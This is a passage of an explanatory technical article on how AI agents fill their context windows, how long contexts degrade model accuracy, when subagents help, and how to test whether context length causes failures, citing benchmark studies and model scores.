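# Single context windows and subagents: when to divide an AI agent's reading

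## How an agent fills its context window, and what a subagent changes

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model use tools. The model can search the web, open files or run commands, then use the results to choose its next step, repeating this until it writes an answer. Agents that do research spend most of their effort on reading, and in the simplest design everything they read stays in the model's input until the task ends. As this text accumulates, answers can get worse, sometimes long before the model runs out of room. One remedy is to give parts of the reading to other agents, called subagents, which read separately and send back only what they found. This has drawbacks, and a single agent does better on some tasks.

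Models process text in tokens. A token can be one character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. As a rule of thumb, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* equates one token of English text with four characters, or three quarters of a word. The ratio depends on the model. Anthropic estimates that a million tokens is about 750,000 words for its Claude models before Opus 4.7, and about 555,000 words from Opus 4.7 onward, because that model introduced a new way of splitting text into tokens.

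The context window is all the text a model can take into account in one call, and the term also refers to the limit on that text's length. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the limit covers the user's question plus the standing instructions, tool descriptions, every earlier message, every tool result, and the output the model is writing, including its reasoning. Anthropic's newest models, from Fable 5.2 down to the small Haiku 5.5, have windows of a million tokens, while some older ones are limited to 200,000.

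A model call has no memory of the call before it, so the program around the model has to send the history again each time. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle as it runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends a prompt. The model either writes its answer or requests a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Subagents vs Agent Skills*, put the same loop into a formula, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

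c(t+1) = c(t) + r(t) + a(t) + o(t)

Here c(t) is the context at step t, r(t) is the text of the model's response, a(t) is its tool call, o(t) is the tool's output, and the plus sign means "append". Nothing on the right-hand side removes text, so the context only grows unless the system shortens it in some other way. As Bolin points out, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, and an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it answers. Many systems can compact a context, which means replacing its earlier parts with a summary, and for some older Claude models Anthropic's servers drop the reasoning from previous turns.

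### What the context consists of

When the task is reading, o(t) is usually by far the largest of the three terms that the loop adds. *Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026), a worked example for developers, includes the log of one run. The agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to compare eight model organisms for research on ageing. It had one review document per organism, each about 41,000 tokens long, and instructions to read them in two batches of four and record a note after each batch.

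| Model call | Context sent (tokens) | What the agent did next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,058 | opened four documents |
| 2 | 166,043 | recorded a note on them |
| 3 | 168,242 | opened the other four |
| 4 | 332,821 | recorded a second note |
| 5 | 335,279 | wrote the comparison |

At the end, text from the eight documents made up 96.3% of the context, and the agent's own prose made up 1.7%. The two steps in which the agent recorded its notes added about 2,200 and 2,500 tokens, so its written findings took up under 5,000 tokens, compared with more than 320,000 tokens of source text it had already read.

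That run is an extreme case, since the agent opened whole documents and did little else. Agents that search for their material fill less of their context with source text. In *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran two such agents on 100 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark with a fixed collection of documents, and examined the last prompt of each run. Excluding the question, instructions and tool descriptions, source text made up 85.0% of the prompt for an agent with a conventional keyword search engine, and 62.3% for one that searched the files directly with terminal commands and could therefore read smaller pieces.

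Most of this text came from documents that the benchmark does not mark as evidence for the answer, which supplied 74.4% of the keyword agent's context and 52.0% of the other's. A page without evidence may still help the agent rule out a candidate or choose its next query, so Kim and colleagues don't call all of this text waste. But the page stays in the prompt after it has served that purpose.

Tool results also make up the largest share of the text in broader collections of runs. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examined real users' sessions with recent models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that tool results took the largest share of the context and kept growing. In *IdeaTrail* (2026), a collection of runs in which agents develop research ideas, tool results account for 76.5% of the recorded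 characters and the agents' reasoning for 21.4%.

This pattern comes from reading, though, and doesn't hold for every agent. *SHERLOC* (2026) describes an agent that locates faults in code. With a Qwen3 reasoning model, it averaged 19,500 tokens of reasoning per task, against 9,000 tokens of tool output. Moving the tool output out of that agent's context window would leave most of the text still there.

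### Overflow and degradation

Suppose a user asks a question that needs one fact from each of 40 reports, and each report is 10,000 tokens long (roughly 5,500 to 7,500 words, depending on the model). An agent that opens them all adds 400,000 tokens of report text to its context window, on top of its instructions and notes.

On a model with a 200,000-token window, this agent fails by overflow, which is easy to see. The window has room for fewer than 20 full reports, because the instructions and notes take space too. Anthropic says that its servers reject any request whose input alone is longer than the window, and that its newer models stop mid-answer if they reach the limit while writing, and return a code that gives the reason. Isabella He worked out where her own run would have overflowed a 200,000-token window. Three calls would have succeeded, the fourth would have needed 332,821 tokens,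 and the task would have ended with half the documents analysed.

The 40 reports fit easily in a million-token window, and the agent returns an answer that looks complete. Some of the 40 facts may still be wrong or missing, because models tend to use a long context less reliably than a short one. This is called context degradation, or popularly "context rot". It produces no error message, and it has no fixed threshold, so a user can't tell from the window size whether a task is safe.

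He's log illustrates only part of the difference. It records the size of the context at each call, so a reader can see exactly where a smaller window would have overflowed. It doesn't include a test of whether the agent remembered the first document less well than the last. Experiments elsewhere suggest that recall suffered in this run, but anyone considering rebuilding an agent needs to check first whether the same is true of that agent.

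### What happens in a subagent call

An agent that starts a subagent, called the orchestrator, uses it as a tool. The orchestrator writes a brief with the instructions and background for one part of the task, and the program opens a fresh context window containing that brief. The subagent then runs its own loop, by the same formula as before, with its own tool calls and its own growing context. When it finishes, the program returns its last message to the orchestrator as the tool result o(t). Everything else the subagent read or wrote stays out of the orchestrator's context.

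The 40-report question is easy to divide. The orchestrator starts eight subagents and assigns five reports to each. Each subagent reads 50,000 tokens of report text into its context window and returns 1,000 tokens, enough for five facts and a note of where each one appears. The orchestrator receives 8,000 tokens in total instead of 400,000.

What a subagent knows at the start depends on the software. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a subagent in the company's toolkit for building agents starts with its own standing instructions, its tool descriptions, usually the project's general instruction file, and the brief. It does not get the orchestrator's conversation, earlier tool results or standing instructions. The orchestrator can pass information to the subagent only through the brief, so the subagent does not receive any file path or decision the brief leaves out. An exception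 is the toolkit's "fork", a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation so far. What a fork reads later still stays out of the orchestrator's context, but the fork's own context starts out as long as the one it copied.

Subagents save space in the orchestrator's context window because the two exchange only short messages, but those messages can leave out something important. *Linglong Agent Service* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) notes that subagents can absorb large tool results and return compressed ones, and that the compression may discard important details. Information missing from either the brief or the returned result is a hand-off loss. In the 40-report case, if a subagent takes a figure from the wrong year, the orchestrator receives a short sentence that states the figure without qualification, and has no report to check it against. It could open the report itself, but that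 would use 10,000 tokens.

A subagent's intermediate work also stays out of the main context only if the orchestrator doesn't load it. *The Orchestrator's Tax*, an essay on Martin Fowler's website, describes a session with three tasks running at once, in which the orchestrator suggested checking on the agents. The tool it used fetched one agent's full raw transcript into the main context, adding tens of thousands of tokens of intermediate reasoning and tool output. Dividing the work had saved about half the waiting time, but this status check undid much of the benefit to the context.

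### Peak context and total tokens

Peak context and total tokens both measure how much text a task involves, but dividing the work affects them differently. Peak context is the longest context that any single model call processes. Total tokens is the number of tokens that models process or write during the task, summed over every call and every agent.

In Isabella He's run, the context peaked at 335,279 tokens on the fifth call. The five contexts in the table add up to 1,003,443 tokens, three times the peak, because each call reprocessed what earlier calls had already processed. The gap is wider in long runs with many small steps. Bolin notes that the amount of text sent over a conversation grows with the square of its length. Prompt caching greatly reduces the cost by reusing the stored processing of an unchanged opening stretch of text at a lower price. It doesn't lower the peak, because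 cached tokens occupy the window like any others.

Degradation depends on how much a single call has to handle, so the peak context length is the figure to watch for quality. In the 40-report example, it falls from 400,000 tokens to 50,000, not counting instructions and notes. The 50,000-token peak is in the subagents, since the orchestrator's context is only 8,000 tokens. Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the effect using reusable packages of task instructions. With stronger models, such as GPT-5.3 Codex and Kimi K2.6, running the packages in subagents lowered the peak on more than 80% of tasks. With weaker models, the reduction was smaller and sometimes the peak rose, probably because the weaker single agents gave up before their contexts had time to grow. Since a low peak can reflect an unfinished task, the comparison is fair only between set-ups that succeed about equally often.

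Total tokens rose substantially in the same experiments. The subagents could not see the orchestrator's context, so the orchestrator had to repeat information from it in each brief. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide for Codex users, warns that subagent workflows use more tokens than comparable single-agent runs because every subagent does its own model and tool work.

Subagents usually increase the total number of tokens processed, but they don't have to. Suppose two subagents had each taken one batch of He's documents and returned their notes. Each would have made one call of about 1,000 tokens and one of about 166,000. With a few thousand more for the orchestrator, the total would be roughly 340,000 tokens, about a third of what the single agent processed, because no call has to include the other batch. This assumes that each subagent opens its four documents, writes its note and stops, but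 real subagents often look further. The cost of the 40-report question, with or without subagents, depends on how many reports an agent opens per call and on the price of cached text.

### Several agents on the same text

Besides dividing the reading, groups of agents can vote or debate. In a vote, several agents answer the same question independently and the program keeps the most common answer. In a debate, the agents criticise one another's answers and revise their own. In both cases, the agents normally all work from the same text. If five agents vote on the 40-report question, each accumulates 400,000 tokens, so the peak is unchanged and the total is about five times as large. The group may well catch errors that one agent would miss.

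Product guides tend to put both uses under one heading. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends subagents for research that would otherwise pull dozens of files into the conversation, and for a second opinion on finished code, because the reviewer has not picked up the first agent's assumptions. The reviewer gets a fresh window, but it goes over the same work as the first agent. Subagents in Claude Code cannot talk to one another, so a debate needs a different and more expensive arrangement, which Anthropic calls agent teams. When an experiment finds that "multi-agent" systems do better or worse than single ones, it matters which kind was tested, because a result about voting is not evidence on whether eight agents should split 40 reports between them.

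## Test whether a long context is causing the failures

An agent that reads 400,000 tokens and then gives a wrong answer may have failed for reasons unrelated to length. It may never have opened the right document, the document may have been wrong, or the question may have been too hard for the model even with the right page in its context. A shorter context would not fix any of these problems.

The basic test is to give the model the same question in two prompts. The full prompt contains everything the agent had in its context. The trimmed prompt has the same instructions and question, but only the passages needed for the answer. For the question about 40 reports, the trimmed prompt might hold 4,000 tokens of report text (100 per fact) instead of 400,000. If the model gets 30 facts right from the full prompt and 39 from the trimmed one, the long context is causing about nine of the errors.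 If it gets 30 right from both, something else is causing the errors.

### Full and trimmed prompts

The best-known use of this test is *Context Rot* (2025), by Chroma, a company that works on retrieval for AI applications. Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. The questions came from LongMemEval, a benchmark in which a model answers from a user's past chats. Some involve a fact that the user later updated, others dates, and others details spread over several conversations. Chroma removed 38 ambiguous or unanswerable questions, leaving 306. The full prompts averaged about 113,000 tokens and the trimmed ones about 300.

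Every model scored much higher on the trimmed prompts. Letting the models reason before answering raised both scores but didn't close the gap. Claude models had the widest gap, mostly because they declined to answer when unsure. For example, when asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat history didn't give the dates, though it did. Whether a refusal is as bad as a wrong answer depends on the application, so a tester should record the two separately.

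The trimmed prompt is shorter, but the model also doesn't have to search for the evidence, because a person has already picked it out. The gap therefore reflects the combined difficulty of finding the passages and using them when they are surrounded by other text. It is also close to the most a cleaner context can gain, because whoever trimmed the prompts knew the answers, whereas a subagent has to find the passages itself.

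Chroma's other experiments look for the causes of the gap, starting from an older test. In 2023 Greg Kamradt published the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides one sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and asks the model for it. The question usually shared key words with the needle, so a model could succeed by matching words. Models were soon scoring nearly 100%, and many people concluded that long contexts worked. Chroma kept the format and changed one thing at a time, at eight text lengths and eleven needle positions.

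For each of two collections, Paul Graham's essays and a set of research papers, Chroma wrote eight needles (sentences for the model to find in the text) that all answered the same question. Some were worded much like the question and others less so. In short texts, the better models found even the loosely matched needles. As the text grew, accuracy fell faster on the loosely matched needles than on the closely matched ones. Only the amount of filler changed, so the difficulty of the question can't explain the drop.

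If the needle gave the best writing advice from a college classmate, a distractor might give the best writing advice from a professor. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the harm grew as the input got longer. GPT models were the most likely to give a confident wrong answer when distractors were present. All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the haystack's sentences than when it left the essays in their original order, and Chroma has no explanation for this. Needles that differed in topic from the surrounding text were easier to find among the essays but hardly easier among the papers. Two collections are too few to show whether the difference in topic matters.

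In the last experiment, which required no searching, models had to copy out a list of 25 to 10,000 words, all identical except for one. Every model copied less accurately as the list grew, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes began producing random strings instead. The output grew along with the input, so the experiment tested long writing as much as long reading.

Chroma found no notable effect of needle position. "Lost in the Middle", the study by Liu and colleagues that made long-context failure widely known, had found that models used information worst when it sat in the middle of the input. For simple lookups this now looks like a weakness of older models, but shuffling the order of the documents takes a tester almost no effort and guards against position effects.

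The tasks were deliberately easy, none involved an agent, and the models are well over a year old. Chroma also has a commercial interest in the finding, since poor long-context performance is a reason to use retrieval software. Chroma has published its code, so others can repeat the work.

### Length without distraction

If a model does worse on the full prompt than on a trimmed one, it may have missed the evidence, or it may have found the evidence and then reasoned badly. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) separates these two possibilities using short problems that models can usually solve. Each prompt starts with a problem's evidence and ends with its question, with up to 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays in between. The problems came from standard benchmarks of school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice knowledge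 (MMLU) and programming (HumanEval), plus an invented task, VarSum, in which the model sees the values of 50 variables and adds three of them.

In a separate run, the model had to recite the evidence and the question word for word. Any difference from the original counted as a failure, so a pass strongly suggests that the model can find the text.

Du and colleagues report accuracy drops of 13.9% to 85% despite perfect retrieval. These are percentage points, and both ends of the range come from the two small open models in the study, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Retrieval was imperfect in the case with the 85-point drop, where Llama's accuracy on VarSum fell from 96% to 11% and its exact recitation fell from 100% to 83%. Llama's 12.3-point drop on school mathematics is also smaller than the reported minimum. MMLU is the cleanest case, because Llama recited 97% of the problems exactly at both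 context lengths, yet its accuracy fell from 63.2% to 39.0%.

The essays might still have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues removed the distraction in stages. They first replaced the essays with blank spaces. Then they masked the filler, blocking the model from taking any of it into account. With the filler masked, the model works from the same words as in the short prompt, but with a large gap in their position numbers. Finally, they moved the spaces to the front, so that the evidence came directly before the question. The table shows how many percentage points Llama's results changed from the short prompt when 30,000 tokens of filler were added.

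| Task | Score on short prompt | Essays in between | Spaces in between | Masked filler in between | Spaces in front, evidence next to question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarSum | about 96% | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 | −20.0 |
| School mathematics | about 87% | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 | −7.1 |
| Multiple choice | about 63% | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 | −19.4 |
| Programming | about 57% | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 | −18.3 |

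On multiple choice the four columns are nearly the same, so most of the harm came from length alone. On VarSum the essays did four times as much harm as spaces in front, so distraction and distance caused most of the harm there. Length alone hurt this model on every task, but how much it mattered varied a lot.

Scores for the study's three larger models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and a Claude Sonnet) mostly fell much less. With 30,000 spaces in between, GPT-4o lost nothing on VarSum, 1.0 point on multiple choice and 7.0 on school mathematics, where Gemini gained 6.2. The Claude results are hard to use because they include identical figures for two unrelated tasks, which looks like a copying error, and a multiple-choice score of under 15%, which is worse than guessing among four options. Du and colleagues didn't check recitation on these models, which sometimes refused to recite, and they ran every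 experiment only once. So the claim that length alone does serious harm rests mainly on two small models that are now old.

Their remedy is also a useful diagnostic. The model first copies out the relevant evidence from the long prompt, then answers from a new prompt that contains only that copy and the question, as if in a fresh chat. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the original prompt, this raised Mistral's score on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on question answering over long sets of documents, but at 128,000 tokens it gained nothing on one of the two tasks and 2.2 points on the other. Copying out the evidence only helps a model that can find it. The small models couldn't do that reliably on the document tasks, and the extra step made their answers worse.

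### Agent histories

An agent's context is a record of actions and results, often in machine-generated formats, and later entries can change the meaning of earlier ones. *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) generates such records from a guessing game. A program hides one item from a list, and a simulated player tries to identify it. In each round, the player queries a search tool for items with certain attributes, makes a guess, and learns which attributes were right and which numbers were too high or too low. Rounds accumulate until the log reaches the desired length, from 32,000 to 4 million tokens. The benchmark then tests a model on the finished log, with 800 questions at each length.

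The model under test doesn't play the game, so the benchmark measures how well it reads an agent's history, not how well it acts. Half of the logs are about Pokémon. In the other half, codes such as "Item_84" replace all the names, so the model can't rely on what it remembers from training. On the task of working out the hidden item from all the clues, GPT-4.1 scored roughly 30–40% on the shorter Pokémon logs, while nearly every model scored close to zero on the coded ones.

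Fang and colleagues also varied how the text was spread over the log. In the verbose format, the search tool returns a complete list of matches for every attribute, so a few rounds fill the log. In the concise format it returns only the items that match all the attributes, and the log needs hundreds of rounds to reach the same length. For each question they calculated how many tokens a model has to go through to find and assemble the evidence. These are the averages for GPT-4.1, all with logs of 128,000 tokens:

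| Log format | Question is about | Tokens to go through | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose, few rounds | feedback on guesses | 536 | 68.2% |
| Concise, many rounds | feedback on guesses | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Concise, many rounds | tool output | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Verbose, few rounds | tool output | 11,440 | 25.3% |

Total length is the same in every row, yet accuracy ranges from 25% to 68%. Some of that range may come from the questions, since those about tool output could be harder. Comparing the two formats on one kind of question at a time is safer. When the answer was inside the tool output, GPT-4.1 scored about 11 points lower with dense tool output than with hundreds of short rounds. When the answer was elsewhere, the model could skip the dense blocks, and it scored 21 points higher than with the short rounds. Token count alone is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent is likely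 to fail.

Length still mattered. Beyond 256,000 tokens, scores fell sharply for two models, with GPT-4.1 below 30 and Gemini 2.5 Flash below 40 at a million, though Grok 4.1 stayed above 50 at 2 million. Fang and colleagues also tried several memory systems that store the history outside the context and fetch parts of it on request. At most lengths these did worse than the same Qwen3 model reading the log directly, probably because every clue counts in this game and the memory systems lost some.

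A live agent's context grows as it takes more steps, so if it fails more often on long runs, the cause could be the longer context or the larger number of steps. If each step succeeds with probability r and a task needs all H steps to succeed, the task succeeds with probability r^H. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right will finish 81% of four-step tasks but only 44% of sixteen-step tasks, even if the length of its context has no effect.

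In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) compared these two causes in 10,664 runs with nine models. Three of the tasks give the model a series of operations: updating account balances, tracking a variable through reassignments, or editing a short string. Mittal presented the same operations in three ways. In the natural version, they arrive one per turn and the full history stays in the context. The compressed version has the same number of turns, but the model gets only the current state and the most recent part of the history. In the padded version, all the operations arrive in a single prompt.

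Success fell faster as steps increased in the compressed version, whereas compression should have helped if the growing context were causing the failures. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% in the natural version, 50% in the compressed one and 33% in the padded one (log-odds slopes of −0.44, −0.69 and −0.40). The natural and padded figures don't differ significantly. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not context length.

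That goes further than the experiment allows. The compressed version removed the agent's record of its own work as well as shortening the context, and Mittal acknowledges that losing this record is a different kind of failure from not finding a fact in a long document. In the other two versions, the text grows with the number of operations, so neither can separate the effect of length from the effect of more steps. The runs had at most 32 short operations, and their contexts were probably tiny compared with those of a research agent. The result does support a warning against cutting an agent's own notes and decisions to save space.

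In a fourth task, which is closer to real agent work, the model makes its own tool calls to follow a hidden chain from node to node. Seven of the nine models succeeded every time at two steps, and none succeeded more than a third of the time at sixteen. Qwen2.5-72B went from 100% at four steps to 87% at eight and 13% at sixteen. Mittal ran this task only in its natural version, so we can't tell which cause was responsible for the steepest decline in the study. The models are also old, and include Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. The paper's projections for real benchmarks are best ignored. It gives a mean per-step reliability of 0.61 and projects 42% success at eight steps, but 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2%. The 42% would make sense only as an average of separate projections for each model and task.

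The studies conflict on whether length alone can cause failures. Performance fell when Chroma, and separately Du and colleagues, added text without adding steps, so length can do harm on its own. Mittal is right that extra steps can also do harm by themselves, but wrong to rule out length. The findings also differ on how much harm length does. Du and colleagues found that small models did worse even when the added text was blank space, while Fang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 coped fairly well with dense text that it could ignore. The strength of the models may explain much of this difference, since the larger models in the blank-space experiments mostly held up well. A fairer test of length against steps would give a live agent more to read while keeping its task the same, as the benchmark LOCA-bench does.

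### Scores for the models of late 2026

The small models Du tested had lost much of their accuracy by 7,500 tokens, while the stronger models of 2025 stayed accurate at much longer lengths on Fang's logs. *Why long context fails*, a DeepLearning.AI lesson, defines a model's effective context length as the length at which its performance begins to degrade. For exact retrieval, that length has increased a lot.

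OpenAI tests its models with MRCR, in which a long conversation contains several near-identical requests and the model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one, such as the third. Anthropic has used GraphWalks, which gives the model a list of connections between points to follow outwards from a starting point. The OpenAI scores below are from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the Claude scores are from Anthropic's system card as quoted by Agentpedia, a site for developers.

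| Model | Test | Score at shorter length | Score at longer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | MRCR v2, eight similar requests | 91.5% (256,000–512,000 tokens) | 73.8% (512,000–1 million) |
| GPT-6 Astra | MRCR v2, eight similar requests | 100.0% (256,000–512,000) | 96.3% (512,000–1 million) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | GraphWalks, following connections | 85.9 (256,000) | 68.1 (1 million) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks, following connections | 91.1 (256,000) | 79.4 (1 million) |

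The shortfall in the longest range shrank from 26.2 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.7 for GPT-6 Astra. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, thinks OpenAI may have overcome one of the field's long-standing problems. Claude models made a similar jump earlier. Aigazine, a news site, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% on MRCR at a million tokens, compared with about 18.5% for its predecessors.

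The Claude decline on GraphWalks looks larger, but the tests aren't comparable because a longer GraphWalks input means a bigger graph, which makes the task harder as well as longer, as Chroma has pointed out. Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens when it only had to identify which points lead directly to a given one. It can evidently find things at that length, but it loses accuracy when it has to chain many findings together. The scores also come from favourable settings. OpenAI lists each model's best result at any reasoning effort, and jc-aiwiki, another secondary site, notes that the Mythos 5 results used maximum effort and averaged five trials.

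Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describe the successors both companies have since released. An agent running on one of these models, or on Google's Gemini 4, should be able to find a stated fact in several hundred thousand tokens, so an overlong context is a weaker default explanation for a wrong answer than it was in 2025. The model may still make mistakes when comparing 40 reports, and the quickest way to find out is to try it on them.

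### How to run the test

The first step is to check the logs of the failed runs to see whether the needed passage was in the context when the agent answered. If it wasn't, the final answer failed for lack of evidence, and the step to examine is the earlier one where the agent chose the wrong search or stopped too soon. The test works on that step too, because the tester can rerun the model on the exact prompt it received at the point of failure, at whichever call that was, and grade what it does next.

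From that saved prompt, make up to five versions. Full and trimmed are essential, and the others help to explain a gap.

| Version | What it contains besides the instructions and question |
|---|---|
| Full | everything the agent had in its context |
| Trimmed | the needed passages and the agent's own notes |
| Padded | the trimmed version plus neutral text, up to the full length |
| Recited | only what the model itself copied out of the full version as relevant |
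| Empty | nothing |

Everything else has to stay fixed: the model version, reasoning effort, tool descriptions, output limit and grading method. The trimmed version should contain the passages word for word, in their original order, with their titles and dates. A summary would add the tester's own understanding to the prompt, and a missing date could make an easy question impossible. The agent's notes should stay in because Mittal's compressed runs suggest that removing them is itself harmful. If the notes already contain the mistake, the model may just be repeating it, so the tester should also run the trimmed version without them.

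The test should include questions that the agent previously got right as well as ones it got wrong, and it should run both versions afresh on all of them. Models vary from run to run, so some of the failures were due to chance, and a test of past failures alone would show better results on a second attempt with any prompt. The test should leave out any question that the model answers correctly from the empty version, because the model can answer it without the supplied text.

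About 100 questions is a reasonable start. Mittal's success rates on the chain task are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 runs for each combination of model and length. With 15 runs, an observed rate of 33% is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 58%. Using the same questions in both versions makes the comparison more precise, because only questions with different outcomes help tell the versions apart. If 20 of 100 questions succeed only with the trimmed prompt and 5 only with the full one, the gap is 15 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 24. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about once in 250 tests. With 30 questions, only a gap of about 25 points or more would be distinguishable from chance.

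Three runs per question and version are enough to show how much the model's answers vary, but they don't replace a wider range of questions, because all three attempts at a question share its peculiarities. Likewise, the 40 facts in the report question aren't 40 independent tests if the model extracts them all in one answer.

If the trimmed version scores clearly higher than the full prompt, the other versions help show why. If the padded score stays near the trimmed one, length is not the problem, and something in the removed material was misleading the model. If the padded score drops to the level of the full prompt, length alone is enough to cause the failure. A recited score near the trimmed one means the model can find the evidence but uses it poorly in a long prompt. A low recited score suggests that the model is failing to find the evidence, and the recited text will show what it missed.

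Ruling out a long context as the cause takes more evidence than confirming it, because a small test can easily miss a real gap between the two versions. The test needs a threshold, set in advance, for how large a gap would justify rebuilding the agent, say 5 points. If the whole 95% interval for the gap lies below that threshold, the long context can be ruled out as a reason to rebuild. When the true gap is close to zero and the two versions disagree on about 10% of the questions, ruling it out takes roughly 150 questions. If they disagree on 25%, it takes nearly 400.

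If the model scores low with both the full and the cleared context, either it can't do the task even with the right passages, or the passages or expected answers are wrong. If it scores high with both, the run went wrong somewhere other than the saved prompt. The next test is then to compare complete runs that have the same number of steps but different amounts of tool output. For instance, the search tool could return ten lines instead of a whole page, provided those lines still contain what the agent needs. If the success rate doesn't change, and longer tasks fail more often in both set-ups, errors are probably accumulating from step to step, so adding a check after each step should help more than shortening the context.

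## Find out why the long context does harm

A performance gap between the full and trimmed prompts shows that the long context does harm, but several faults can produce that gap. Some come from the amount of text, and a subagent's fresh window removes them. Others come from particular pieces of text, such as an outdated figure, and can carry over into the new window with the task. In some experiments on these faults, researchers changed the suspected cause and saw performance change too, while in others they found only a correlation.

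### Attention spread over more tokens

A language model combines information from different parts of its input through attention. For the token it is processing, the model computes a query, a list of numbers that represents which information is relevant, and scores each earlier token by comparing the query with a key computed for that token. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to one by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The model takes in information from each token in proportion to its weight.

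Suppose one token among n holds the needed fact, and its score is higher than all the others by g. Only differences between scores matter, so the other scores can be set to 0 and the relevant one to g. Since e^0 = 1, the other tokens contribute n − 1 to the total, and the relevant token gets:

weight = e^g / (e^g + n − 1)

With g = 10, e^g is about 22,000, and the weight falls like this:

| Tokens in the context | Weight on the relevant token |
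|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 |
| 50,000 | 0.31 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 |
| 400,000 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 |

In the 40-report example, the weight is 0.05 for the single agent and 0.31 for a subagent with five reports. Keeping the weight constant requires the score to rise by 2.3 points for every tenfold increase in length. In *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that the score advantage needed to guarantee a given weight grows with the logarithm of the length.

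*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that attention must eventually spread out in any standard transformer, because the scores stay within a fixed range however long the input gets. A wider range delays this. The paper measures the range in two Gemma models reading about 4,000 tokens of code. Across the models' attention heads (separate attention calculations that run in parallel), the gap between the highest and lowest score averaged 5.7 in one model and 5.8 in the other, so g = 10 is generous for a typical head. But the widest gaps were 14.8 and 32.7. With g = 14.8, the formula still gives a weight of about 0.7 at a million tokens, and with g = 32.7 the loss is negligible. A single head with such a wide gap may be enough to retrieve a fact.

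The formula also covers only one layer and treats all irrelevant tokens as equal. In a real model, later layers can amplify a weak signal, and the model can copy a passage into its reasoning and work from the copy. Blank filler may score so low that it gets almost no weight, while a near-copy of the right passage gets a lot. The calculation shows why length can matter, but it can't predict any model's accuracy.

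Bansal and colleagues looked for the effect by asking Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to find one faulty entry in a log of bank transactions. As the log grew from 512 to 9,560 tokens, the share of attention on the faulty entry fell from 0.46 to 0.04 and accuracy fell from 36% to 1%. This is only a correlation, and a longer log is also harder because the model has more transactions to check.

They then briefly trained the model on the log itself, changing only the parameters that produce the queries. At 9,560 tokens, this raised the attention share to 0.25 and accuracy to 8.4%. On a similar task with a bug planted in 10,000 tokens of code, the share rose from 0.12 to 0.35 and accuracy from 10% to 20%. So a low attention share causes some of the failures, but it can't be the whole cause. With the retrained queries, the attention share on the bank task was almost the same at 512 and 2,536 tokens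 (0.42 and 0.41), yet accuracy fell from 28% to 14.4%.

If attention is spread too thin, the agent's record would show it overlooking a fact that is plainly in the context, or reporting that fact as missing. The agent would find the fact once the other text was removed, and adding neutral padding would be enough to make it fail again. A fresh window should help because it shortens the context.

### Too much to combine at once

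A model may find every fact and still fail to combine them. *Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to limited bandwidth inside the model. In its account, wherever the input is split in two, everything the answer needs from the first part must reach the second either as a few selected tokens or as a short summary that the model made without access to the second part.

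Looking up one item requires passing one token from one part of the input to another, however long the input is. Deciding whether a list has more ones than zeros requires passing a running count, which takes more bits as the list grows. Deciding whether a chain of links connects two points requires passing far more information. Schnabel and colleagues call a problem hard if the bandwidth it needs keeps growing with the input.

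Schnabel and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models, without long reasoning, on 100 instances of each problem at each length. Most of the models handled the easy problems at every length. On the hard ones, even the large models did no better than guessing at a length of 200. The same split appeared with hotel reviews, where models were much better at finding the one negative review than at judging whether most were positive. But with no limit on how much they wrote, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did very well on the hard problems, sometimes using more than 10,000 tokens of reasoning. The researchers don't know why the bandwidth is so small.

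Piriyakulkij and colleagues cite this theory to explain why agents get worse as their contexts grow. They also lengthened the starting context with descriptions of unneeded tools, and accuracy fell less when the skill packages ran in subagents. This is good evidence that separate windows protect an agent from clutter. We can learn little about bandwidth from it, because Schnabel's models failed due to how much they had to combine, even on inputs that were tiny by an agent's standards.

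An agent with this problem quotes individual facts correctly but gets the count, the ranking or the chain of reasoning wrong. Subagents help if each part of the text yields a short partial result that the orchestrator can combine, such as a count. They don't help if the reasoning has to move back and forth across all the parts. In that case, more reasoning in a single window is more likely to work.

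### Position in the context

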